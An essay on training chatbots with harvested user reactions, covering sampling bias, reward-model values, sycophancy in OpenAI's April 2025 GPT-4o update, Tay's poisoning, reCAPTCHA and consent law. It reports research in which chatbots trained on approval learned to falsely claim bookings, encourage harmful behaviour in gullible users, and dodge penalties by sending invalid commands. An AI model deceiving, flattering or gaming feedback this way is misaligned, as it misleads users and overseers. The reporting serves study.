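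In India, the same Facebook-based project overestimated vaccination by 37% on average with a median of 25,000 responses, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. A survey with a median of 2,700 responses was off by 14%. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate, and 29 of them missed it by more than chance would explain.

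We can check a survey about vaccines against official counts. No such count exists of how many people prefer frank answers, so a company that trains on people's reactions could be 17 points off and have no way of noticing.

### Which groups reward models agree with

Another approach is to start from the finished model and look for the people whose opinions it matches. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this with seven openly available reward models. Many of its questions came from Pew surveys on topics such as science, politics and personal relationships, and others from PRISM, a collection of conversations with known participants.

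Elle gave each reward model a question with each possible answer and recorded the scores. Elle then converted the scores into percentages, so that if "yes" scored one point more than "no", "yes" received 73%. Finally, Elle measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of a particular group of people, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. Measured against all PRISM participants together, the best model scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. A model that did badly with one group tended to do badly with the others.

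But the models tended to match the same groups better than others. Elle ranked 60 groups by how well each model matched them on the Pew questions, then compared the rankings using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups, at 0.91, and least similar for US citizenship, at 0.05. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group made almost no difference.

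The results don't show that Southerners without degrees supplied the training data. One reason is that a reward model that gives every answer about the same score will look fairly close to any group whose members disagree with one another, so a high match can mean that the model barely distinguishes between answers.

The values may also come from the model that the developer started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to forms of "Love". The raters were the same, so they can't explain the difference.

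Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models to see whether more preference data would remove the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. The gap narrowed, but the two versions came close together only after roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. In another pair of models, which other researchers had trained by a different method, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs.

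Training on example answers can also matter more than training on people's reactions. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through their training and found that this step generally set their values, while later preference training rarely changed those values much. The researchers also got different values from the same preference data when they changed only the training method.

A better test would train the same starting model twice, in the same way, on reactions from two different groups. Any consistent difference between the two resulting models would come from the contributors. Elle's study can show whose opinions a reward model resembles, which is useful to know before using the model, but it can't show whose reactions caused the resemblance.

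### The people who never volunteer

A company could avoid unreliable harvested data by paying people to judge its chatbot's answers, but paid raters are an unusual group too. They have looked for this kind of work, have time for it, and follow the company's instructions. People who volunteer for studies are unusual in other ways. A lorry driver who would never take rating work or volunteer for a study may still ask a chatbot about a sore back and complain when the answer doesn't help. A billion users write in dozens of languages, so harvested input will include many people whom no rating team would reach.

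Meng's formula gives this argument some support. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those people with administrative records covering 80% of the population. The records are more accurate unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the limit falls to about 13 times, and Meng would no longer be confident in the records. ChatGPT reaches 44% of American adults, and the share who supply usable reactions must be far smaller.

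Data can also come from more kinds of people and still include them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a company hires 10,000 raters, and 55% of them prefer frank answers when the true figure is 50%, an error of five points. The 100 million contributors in the earlier example would be off by 1.5 points if the correlation were 0.01, but by 7.5 points if it were 0.05. Either group could therefore be closer to the true figure, and nobody can tell which from the logs.

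To find out whether paid raters or users whose reactions were harvested are the better source for a particular norm, researchers would first have to choose which population counts. They would then show a random sample of that population, including people who don't use chatbots, the same pairs of answers that both groups had judged. The group whose judgments were closer to the sample's would be the better source for that norm. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for other norms, since paid raters might have typical views on politeness but unusual politics. They would also have to ask some of the users what their reactions had meant. Otherwise, they might misread the reactions and attribute the resulting differences to the mix of people.

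Companies could start by publishing how many people opt out, how many ever react, and what share of the reactions comes from the most active 1%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by country, age and type of first name, but it gives none of these figures.

### Why reweighting is difficult

Pollsters usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. If men supplied 80% of the reactions but make up half of the population, each man's reaction would get a weight of 0.625 and each woman's a weight of 2.5. The collector has to know which reactions came from men and which came from women to do this.

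OpenAI does not collect users' gender. For its statistics, it guesses gender from first names and leaves out people whose names are not typically masculine or feminine. It knows users' ages only if they have stated them. Forum writers often use nicknames, and the votes on their comments come with no personal details.

Even with complete records of age and gender, reweighting would work only if the contributors in each group thought like the rest of that group. A woman of 70 who chats with an AI every evening may not be typical of women her age. If she is one of very few in the data, a large weight would also give her personal quirks a lot of influence. Reweighting cannot make up for a group that is missing altogether.

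*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the standard calculation of how much weighting reduces accuracy doesn't reveal any bias that remains afterwards. A company could therefore reweight its data, get a reassuring figure and still be wrong, as the Census Bureau was about vaccines.

To do better, the company would need to know more about its contributors, such as their education, religion and politics. It could ask them, but then it would have to explain why it wanted to know. It could also guess from their chats, but that would mean taking even more information from people who don't know it is collecting any.

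## What contributors and collectors stand to gain

Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula has what they wanted once the formula works. They gain nothing by explaining that the answer was too long or its tone patronising, and they have even less reason to do so if they don't know that a model is learning from them. The company gains from collecting many such conversations, from not paying for them and from customers who come back. Both sides can get what they want without anybody judging the answer carefully.

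### What the company counts

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why companies like to train on users' reactions. The reactions are free, so a company can keep training without paying people to label answers, and a model that satisfies users is also good for business. (This is Marcus Williams, not the Williams who studied Amazon's drivers.)

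OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares more about whether they leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the return rate had become an important measure by April 2025, and that an October memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A person who comes back because the chatbot flattered them raises the return rate as much as one who comes back because it solved their problem.

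The company's interests can also shape the data before any user reacts. Meta, for example, chose hearts as a training signal partly because hearts predicted that new users would stay. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. After training, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

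### Praise for not refusing

Users often have their own reasons for praising a chatbot. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from Chatbot Arena and WildChat and labelled each user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or neither. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations separately and mostly agreed.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the larger samples. On hand-labelled conversations, it chose correctly between praise, complaint and neither only 55.4% of the time. A collector that relied on such labels would misread many of its users.

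The researchers then compared requests that had led to praise, requests that had led to complaints and randomly chosen messages, using 1,000 of each from both collections. An automatic scoring tool rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others, which fits the researchers' finding that users tend to praise a chatbot for not refusing. Some Chatbot Arena users were trying to get the chatbot to do something harmful and encouraged it with praise, so the praise was part of the host task.

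The difference in toxicity was small, and praise did not always mean this. On WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, requests that led to praise were better written on average than others. Some of those users were probably just thanking the chatbot for a good answer to a difficult question.

Training on users' reactions gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour the kinds of answers users had praised over those they had criticised. Vicuna's score hardly changed on a test of short questions. On a harder test based on real requests, it fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on Chatbot Arena data and to 24.3 after training on WildChat data. Mistral improved in three of four comparisons and barely changed in the fourth.

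They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers to address each complaint, then trained the models on the rewrites. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, written without any user feedback. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored higher on the short questions when trained on the rewrites (6.86 compared with 6.19), but lower on the harder test (23.4 compared with 28.7). Mistral scored much lower on the harder test with the rewrites (31.8 compared with 56.2).

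The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests in the harder test less closely because those requests already spell out what the user wants. Jin and colleagues got better results from WildChat complaints, but only after heavy filtering. Harvested reactions cost nothing to collect, but a company may have to spend a lot on sorting them before they improve a model.

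### The update that test users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company giving users' approval too much weight. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Automatic tests before the release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were more likely to return each day. But some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI had no release check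 for flattery, and it decided to release the new version because users had responded well.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained publicly about absurd flattery. One had jokingly asked whether a soggy cereal café was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

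The users in the A/B test and the people who complained were judging different things, though they may also have disagreed. Someone who rates a single reply often can't yet tell whether its praise is deserved. The people who complained had noticed that the chatbot praised everything. They were also OpenAI's most vocal users, so their opinions may not have been typical.

Some people wanted an agreeable chatbot. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, but that could be about 100,000 people. Critics had called GPT-4o too agreeable in general, but the version these users defended was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. A company that removes flattery will therefore act against some users' real wishes, and it can't tell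 from thumbs-up clicks which users would still want flattery after thinking about it.

### How much weight approval gets

A simple example shows how a small change in weights can produce a flattering model. Suppose a company scores each answer like this:

total = m × main score + w × approval score

The main score measures qualities such as accuracy, the approval score predicts whether users will like the answer, and m and w are the weights the company gives them. A frank answer gets 1.0 on the main score and 0.2 on approval, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.8. If m is 1, the frank answer's total is 1.0 + 0.2w and the flattering answer's is 0.7 + 0.8w. The flattering answer has the higher total when w is above 0.5, because the 0.6w it gains on approval is then more than the 0.3 it loses on the main score.

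Now suppose the company starts with weights of 1 and 0.3 and considers two changes:

| Weights | Main (m) | Approval (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| More weight on approval | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Less weight on the main score | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The frank answer still wins after either change alone, but the flattering one wins after both, so a team that tested each change separately would not see the problem. OpenAI describes something similar, in that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. It has not published its weights, so nobody outside the company can check how closely the example fits.

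One remedy is to stop approval from making up for a poor main score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for predicted hearts only if its answer also scores high on helpfulness. If the company in the example required a main score of at least 0.8, it would reject the flattering answer whatever weight it gave to approval. This works only if the main score goes down when an answer is flattering.

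*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a different limit, which keeps the trained model as close as possible to a normally trained one without letting it become more sycophantic than the starting model. If the starting model already flatters people, this limit does not make it franker.

Researchers disagree about how often that is the case. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but another researcher could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models. Yang and colleagues, who found most of the sycophancy in place before preference training, also found an internal pattern associated with flattery in each of three models and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most consisted of example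 answers, which developers select. Yang and colleagues argue that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers, who tend to benefit when a flattering model keeps people engaged.

### Training on nothing but approval

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot only on users' approval. They simulated the users with language models, since repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The simulated users talked about personal problems, tried to book tickets, asked whether to do something risky or raised political questions, and then rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot, a small Llama model, on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

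In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. After training, it often claimed to have made the booking. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour if the user wanted that encouragement.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the conversations about personal problems easy to win over, with descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

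Attempts to prevent the harm worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to improve the conversations about personal problems, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying about having made a booking, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

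Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would react, so their experiments don't measure how many real people reward harmful answers. They reply that a small minority of such people is enough. But their model could read clues about each user's character that a real chatbot might not have.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", half of them by people whom readers had blamed. Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the blamed posters of any fault. After training, that figure hardly changed if none of the simulated users had wanted validation, but it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share who did.

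The model still distinguished between blamed and blameless posters at least as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty didn't help much. When a quarter or half of the users in training sought validation, the share of blamed posters whom the model cleared rose by 13 points among those who made no request and by 11 points among those who asked to be told when they were wrong. Training on users who want flattery therefore also makes the model more flattering to people who want a frank opinion.

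When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, the result was closer to Williams and colleagues' finding. The model told at least 96% of validation seekers that they were not in the wrong, whether or not that was true, and cleared other blamed posters less often than before training. A company that trains on users' reactions may therefore get a chatbot that flatters everybody if it doesn't know what each user wants, or one that flatters selectively if it knows more about them. Zhang and colleagues used only one family of simulated users, and real people may react differently.

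Some evidence from real users supports the assumption that people sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. In some other conversations, users had sent a personal message written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This evidence does not show that training on users' approval made Claude's answers worse.

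Researchers also know little about what people regard as flattery. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how studies measure sycophancy and found none that asked people how they perceived it. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 150 replies, and the automatic judges usually agreed with them about whether a reply cleared the poster of blame. But the checkers had not asked for the advice, and someone who had might think the same reply was just kind.

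### When users notice that something is wrong

Programmers who use Cursor want code that works, and the company measures whether they keep the changes its model makes. Users' interests and the company's are closer in coding than in a conversation about someone's marriage, and users are likely to notice a bad answer sooner. In Jackson and colleagues' test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's changes after it was trained on their reactions.

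Even so, the model learned ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had sent an invalid command, so the model could avoid a penalty on a difficult task by sending one. Later, the model began responding with questions instead of making risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, since people with work to do will notice when the model fails them. That is plausible for code, although Cursor did not rely on users' reactions alone; it discovered the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. A person whose bad business plan receives praise may not discover the problem for months, when it is too late to rate the response.

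### When people know that a system learns from them

Microsoft openly said that its chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, would learn from conversations. It wrote on Tay's website that the chatbot got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Within a day, Tay was posting hateful messages. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a weakness the company had missed.

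The attackers knew that Tay learned from users, and because Tay posted in public, they could see almost immediately what worked. People trying to influence a chatbot whose company trains on old conversations might wait months for a result and never know whether they had caused it.

In 2009 a group of pranksters tried to corrupt reCAPTCHA's data. They had been using automated programs to rig a Time magazine online poll, and the programs stopped working when Time added reCAPTCHA. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) reports that the group knew how reCAPTCHA worked and that some members planned to enter the same wrong word over and over.

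Von Ahn said this did not work. The group submitted about 200,000 answers, while reCAPTCHA was serving more than 400 million puzzles a week, so the attackers would rarely see the same unknown word often enough to outvote everybody else. Von Ahn estimated that they would have needed at least 100 times as many answers to have any effect, and said there were other defences.

The group then went back to rigging the poll, this time by hand. To save time, its members tried to skip the words they thought reCAPTCHA could not check. They were no longer trying to damage the data, but they had no reason to help with the transcription either.

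### Does secrecy protect the data?

A company might conclude from Tay that it is safer not to tell people about the training, since people who don't know that their reactions train a model have no reason to fake them. The argument is stronger for norms than for scanned words. reCAPTCHA could test each person with a word it already knew and decide who saw which word. A chatbot company has no agreed answer to check a moral opinion against, and its users choose what to talk about, so an organised group can concentrate on one subject.

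Suppose a company has 2,000 sincere reactions to answers about a local dispute, and 1,100 favour a neutral answer over a partisan one. If a group adds 500 reactions favouring the partisan answer, it gets 1,400 out of 2,500, or 56%. Those 500 reactions would make no difference among hundreds of millions, but they decide the result on this subject.

Keeping the training secret would prevent this only if the group never found out. Companies' help pages, research papers and blog posts describe how they use people's reactions, and people who want to influence a model are the most likely to read these descriptions. Most other users would still be unaware of the training, so they would not know to speak up. Telling everyone might bring in more sincere reactions, but if opinion stayed divided in the same way, the company in the example would need more than 5,000 of them for the neutral answer to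 win.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent the problems that arise when people are unaware that they are training a model. The Chatbot Arena users who praised a chatbot to get harmful answers were trying to influence the conversation they were in, so they didn't need to know about training. A person who doesn't know that a click will affect other people's answers has no reason to consider those people. Players of the ultimatum game rejected more unfair offers when they knew they were training an AI, so some people take more care when they know.

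A company can also keep its defences secret without hiding the training. After the attack on the Time poll, the developer Scott C asked in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA* (2009) how to protect a similar site. The reCAPTCHA team advised waiting before removing suspicious votes, so that attackers could not work out how the site had detected them. Von Ahn's team had announced reCAPTCHA's purpose and published its basic rules, and the attack still failed.

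After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes invite volunteers to try a new model and comment on it before release. Volunteers know what their comments are for, and OpenAI doesn't have to tell them how it detects manipulation. But it has to recruit them, while hundreds of millions of other users supply reactions for free.

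## Whether the contributors consented

Volunteers who try out a new chatbot know that their comments may change it. Most other people whose reactions train a chatbot have only accepted its terms of service. Here is a simple argument that the company wrongs them:

1. Anyone who uses a person's judgment for a new purpose needs that person's informed and voluntary agreement.
2. People do not give such agreement by accepting terms of service or leaving a default setting alone.
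3. Covert harvesting relies on terms and defaults, or on no agreement at all.
4. So covert harvesting wrongs the contributor.

People who reject the argument usually say that a company doesn't always have to ask for consent, or that terms of service and default settings count as asking.

### When a company needs permission

A greengrocer who notices that customers leave the small apples behind will order bigger ones. This uses the customers' judgment without their permission, and nobody minds. In *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing*, the law professor Eric Goldman discusses how Google uses the links between websites to rank them, so that everyone who adds a link helps Google a little. Goldman sees this as a side benefit, like those people create for one another all the time, rather than as work for Google. If every such use required permission, we would all be wronging one another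 constantly.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argues in *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (2008) that people can't refuse to help a cause if they don't know they are helping it. People normally have some choice about which goals their intelligence serves. For example, they can refuse to work for a tobacco company, and even defence lawyers who can't turn down a client have chosen their profession.

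This suggests a more modest rule, which is to ask for consent only when people couldn't easily guess the purpose and some would have good reason to object. Under this rule, the greengrocer doesn't need to ask, but a company that uses someone's messages about a divorce to teach a chatbot how to comfort strangers probably does.

### What accepting the terms amounts to

A company can reply that people often agree to things without knowing the details, as patients do when they consent to an operation without knowing which instruments the surgeon will use. But people who accept an AI company's terms are often in a worse position than those patients, who can ask about the instruments, are unlikely to find the answer shocking, and can refuse the operation.

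Many contributors couldn't find out about the training even if they tried. The news site Cybernews read the privacy policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries for a 2026 ranking. According to Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train*, 63% did not clearly disclose whether they train models on users' data, and 65% did not clearly disclose how long they keep it. Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data* adds that 42% did not address training on users' data at all and another 21% were vague about it. Cybernews judged only what the companies had written, so some that don't mention training may not train on users' data. The survey also counts every company equally, regardless of how many users it has.

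The largest American developers disclose more, but not always where users would look. When King and colleagues read the privacy policies in force in May 2025, Amazon's did not mention AI training. Amazon instead disclosed in a chatbot notice that it might use people's interactions to improve its AI models. People are more likely to see such a notice than to open a privacy policy, but the researchers found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

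Companies also change their terms after people have accepted them, so even someone who read the terms carefully when signing up would have to keep rereading them. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in. It then began to train on chats unless users opted out, and to keep the chats of those who didn't for five years instead of 30 days. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) tracked changes to companies' terms throughout 2025 and found that large technology companies were collecting more data for AI training, including people's interactions with AI.

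Few people have time to read all the privacy policies they encounter, which would take hundreds of hours according to research cited by King and colleagues. Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* describes a security company's survey in which 48% of respondents said they read privacy policies, up from 43% in 2025. Some of them probably skim, and even careful readers wouldn't have learned about the AI training from many of the policies.

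*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training*, a guide published in October 2026 by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that many AI tools collect data on how people use them by default, and that what people can do about it depends on the tool. An untouched setting looks the same whether the user agrees with the training, doesn't care about it or has never heard of it, so the company can't treat it as consent. Even people who find the setting may not get what they chose, since a ChatGPT user who has opted out can still hand over an entire conversation by pressing thumbs-up.

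King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' data from training, so they could hardly argue that they need everyone's chats to run the service. Ordinary users have to ask for the privacy that paying organisations get by default. Teenagers' chats raise a further problem because children cannot legally consent, even if they read all the terms. Google trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in, and Microsoft doesn't train on those of signed-in users under 18. The researchers think that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably train on teenagers' chats by default.

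Accepting terms or leaving a default on doesn't amount to consent for most people who don't know their input is used for training. An adult who has read a clear notice and left the setting on has consented, but that person's input isn't covert. A company could get real agreement by asking a plain question at sign-up and making "no" as easy to choose as "yes".

### The lawsuit over the second word

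Even if people haven't agreed, the use of their input may be too trivial to wrong them. A US court took a similar view in a case about reCAPTCHA, the login test in which people typed one word that Google already knew and another that it wanted transcribed.

In August 2014 Gabriela Rojas-Lozano of Massachusetts had to type two such words to open a Gmail account. The following January she sued Google for herself and other users. She argued that Google hid from users that it made money from the transcriptions, by doing some of them for clients such as the New York Times and by showing advertisements on Google Books and Google Maps. A sample prompt in her complaint described the test only as "necessary to prevent automated signups". She asked for damages and restitution.

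To get her account, Rojas-Lozano had accepted terms of service that required all disputes to be heard in courts in Santa Clara County, California, under California law. The Massachusetts court therefore transferred the case to California, where Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2016), in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.*, dismissed it. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Corley heard no evidence about what users knew.

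Rojas-Lozano had made four claims. One was under Massachusetts consumer law, and Corley rejected it because the parties had agreed to California law.

Another claim was under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which prohibits misleading people about goods and services. Rojas-Lozano had to show that Google had left out an important fact, that this had affected what she did, and that she had suffered damage. But she had not told the court what she saw on her screen or claimed that she would have acted differently if she had known. She had not shown any loss either, since "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage". Corley did not think that a reasonable consumer would expect payment for a few seconds of typing. She cited a 1946 Supreme Court decision that allows employers to disregard a few seconds or minutes of extra work. She also held that reCAPTCHA was neither a good nor a service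 under the Act.

The third claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, failed for some of the same reasons. Rojas-Lozano argued that California policy is that people should be paid for their work, but she could not point to a law that gave this right to a non-employee who types one word. Corley also weighed the harm to users, if any, against the benefits, which included a free email account and improvements to Google Maps and Google Books. She rejected the final claim, that Google had enriched itself unjustly, because she had found no underlying wrongdoing.

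Judges often let plaintiffs amend a complaint and try again, but Corley refused. At the hearing, Rojas-Lozano's lawyer admitted he had never asked her whether she would have declined to type the word if she had known its purpose. Corley wrote that "it defies common sense that the answer would be yes".

The judge was probably right that hardly anyone would give up an email account to avoid typing a word from an old newspaper. But her ruling is about whether Rojas-Lozano lost anything, and the argument from consent doesn't depend on loss. If a neighbour borrows your ladder while you are out, you may lose nothing and might have said yes, but you can still reasonably expect him to ask. Both wrongs are small, and Google could have avoided its own by adding a line of text to tell users how it would use their typing.

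Riley and Mason-Wilkes propose a notice beside the puzzle explaining what the answer is for. Anyone who objected could take the security test alone. Offering that choice would have been easy with the two-word puzzle because the unknown word did nothing for security. A user in a hurry might find the notice more annoying than the typing, which is a good reason not to ask every time, but Google could have asked Gmail users once.

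The burden is harder to call trivial when the input is a conversation. A chat about a rash or a failing marriage can reveal a great deal about a person, whereas typing "morning" reveals nothing. Corley also relied on what a reasonable consumer would consider important, and consumers may see chatbots differently. When S&P Global (2026) asked Americans about their concerns for the future of generative AI, the most common answer was risks to their data privacy, chosen by 51.3%. Many would use a chatbot anyway, since 54% had already tried such tools. Still, a judge couldn't simply assume that none of them would have opted out if the company had told them about the training.

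### A free service and a public benefit

Corley counted the free email account in Google's favour, and chatbot companies can make the same point, since users get help with their spreadsheets and the company gets material to learn from. Sellers don't usually tell customers how much profit they make. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, a post about the ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the two sides of an exchange rarely gain equally, and that this alone is no reason to sue.

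But the baker's customers know how much they are paying. People who don't know about the training can't judge whether the service is worth what they give for it. Some contributors also don't get a free service in return. OpenAI trains on the chats of people who pay for a personal account, unless they opt out, and a forum user whose posts a company scrapes may never have used its chatbot.

Harvested input can also benefit the public. reCAPTCHA made old newspapers searchable, and people who report spam help protect others from it. Von Ahn seems to have believed that a good purpose would make people more willing to contribute. Riley and Mason-Wilkes quote him as saying in 2009 that the puzzles could be used to digitise cheques, but that "banks already make enough money". But users who would resent working for a bank have a reason to want to know whom they are working for. Google, one of the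 world's richest companies, bought reCAPTCHA that same year and then benefited from users' typing.

Sometimes a public benefit justifies leaving people uninformed for a while. Searles and colleagues kept their reCAPTCHA study secret while it ran, because people who know they are being timed may hurry. But they had an ethics board's approval and told everyone afterwards. A company that defends covert harvesting as a public good could accept the same two conditions.

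### Players who hunt protesters

Covert harvesting is probably not acceptable just because the contributors come to no harm. In *Work the new digital sweatshops*, Zittrain (2009) imagines Iran's leaders using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for tiny paid tasks, to identify people who had taken part in demonstrations. Workers would compare photographs of the demonstrators with those of the country's 72 million citizens, without knowing whom they were working for. He estimated the cost at $17,000 per protester.

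*The sinister powers of crowdsourcing* (Campbell, 2009) describes a procedure in which each worker would see a face from a protest and five random photographs from Iran's identity card database, and say whether any matched. Zittrain added that the task could become an addictive game, which people in India or the United States might play on their lunch break with "no idea of the implications of what they are doing".

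The estimate looks too low for this procedure. Showing 72 million photographs five at a time takes 14.4 million comparisons, which would cost $144,000 even at one cent each. But people who played the game would make the comparisons without pay.

Many of these players would be horrified to learn that they had helped the police find a protester. They could seriously complain that somebody used them to do something they would have refused to do, even though they lose nothing they would miss. Each comparison takes a few seconds, the game is free, and they enjoy it. Google's defenders could say the same about reCAPTCHA. The worst harm falls on the protester, who never played, so weighing what the players lose against what they gain would leave out that harm.

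Parts of this have happened. In his 2008 paper, Zittrain describes spammers who offered free pornography to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, then used the answer to get into the website it came from and post there. According to Zittrain's blog The Future of the Internet, his nightmare also inspired a group called The Extraordinaries to enlist people online to match faces in the search for those missing after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Someone comparing two faces on a screen can't tell from the pictures whether they are helping a worried family or the secret police.

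Goldman considers this Zittrain's strongest point, but he doubts that disclosure would solve the whole problem, because some people need money so badly that they would take the job anyway. He also questions whether players of ordinary picture-labelling games would make better decisions, or have more fun, if they knew what the organisers gained. He is probably right about pictures of cars, but some purposes are controversial, and a company can't find out which of its contributors would object without telling them what it is doing.

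Zittrain recommends disclosure and a way to opt out. He compares this to a tag that website owners can add to a link so that Google does not treat it as approval, which lets them link to a page they despise without helping it rise in the search results. Most chatbot users have no similar way to mark a single thank-you as mere politeness while leaving the rest of the conversation available for training.

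### Whether a few seconds can be labour

Some critics object less to the secrecy than to who profits. In Marxist theory, a company exploits people when it keeps the surplus value that their labour produces. On this view, people work unpaid for technology companies when they solve a reCAPTCHA, mark an email as spam, add songs to a playlist that trains a recommendation system, or post pictures that a company uses to train an image generator. They don't know that they are training anything, and the company turns something they did for their own reasons into a product. Asking for their consent would not end the exploitation, because employees also agree to their jobs and, according to Marx, employers exploit them anyway.

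In citizen science projects such as Galaxy Zoo, members of the public knowingly help researchers. Riley and Mason-Wilkes call reCAPTCHA "dark citizen science" because most of the people who provide similar help through it don't know they are doing so, and because its public benefit is questionable.

They don't think openness removes every problem. Galaxy Zoo's team used 7.5 million of its volunteers' classifications to train a program that now sorts galaxies with 99% accuracy, measured against experts. The volunteers knew what they were doing, but they may still have helped make themselves and some paid researchers unnecessary.

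"Labour" is an odd word for some of these activities. Someone who marks an email as spam is tidying their own inbox and gets a better filter in return. If that is labour, choosing an apple may be too. Goldman complains that Zittrain's examples mix up work, play and other ways people choose to spend their time. The wages would also be tiny. At $7.50 an hour, the rate Searles and colleagues used, the 9.8 seconds it takes to solve a distorted-text puzzle are worth about two cents, so a person would earn about one cent for typing the second word.

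The critics have a good answer to Corley's remark that no reasonable consumer would expect payment. People don't expect payment for work nobody has told them they are doing, so their expectations can't settle whether the company owes them anything, though this doesn't show that it does.

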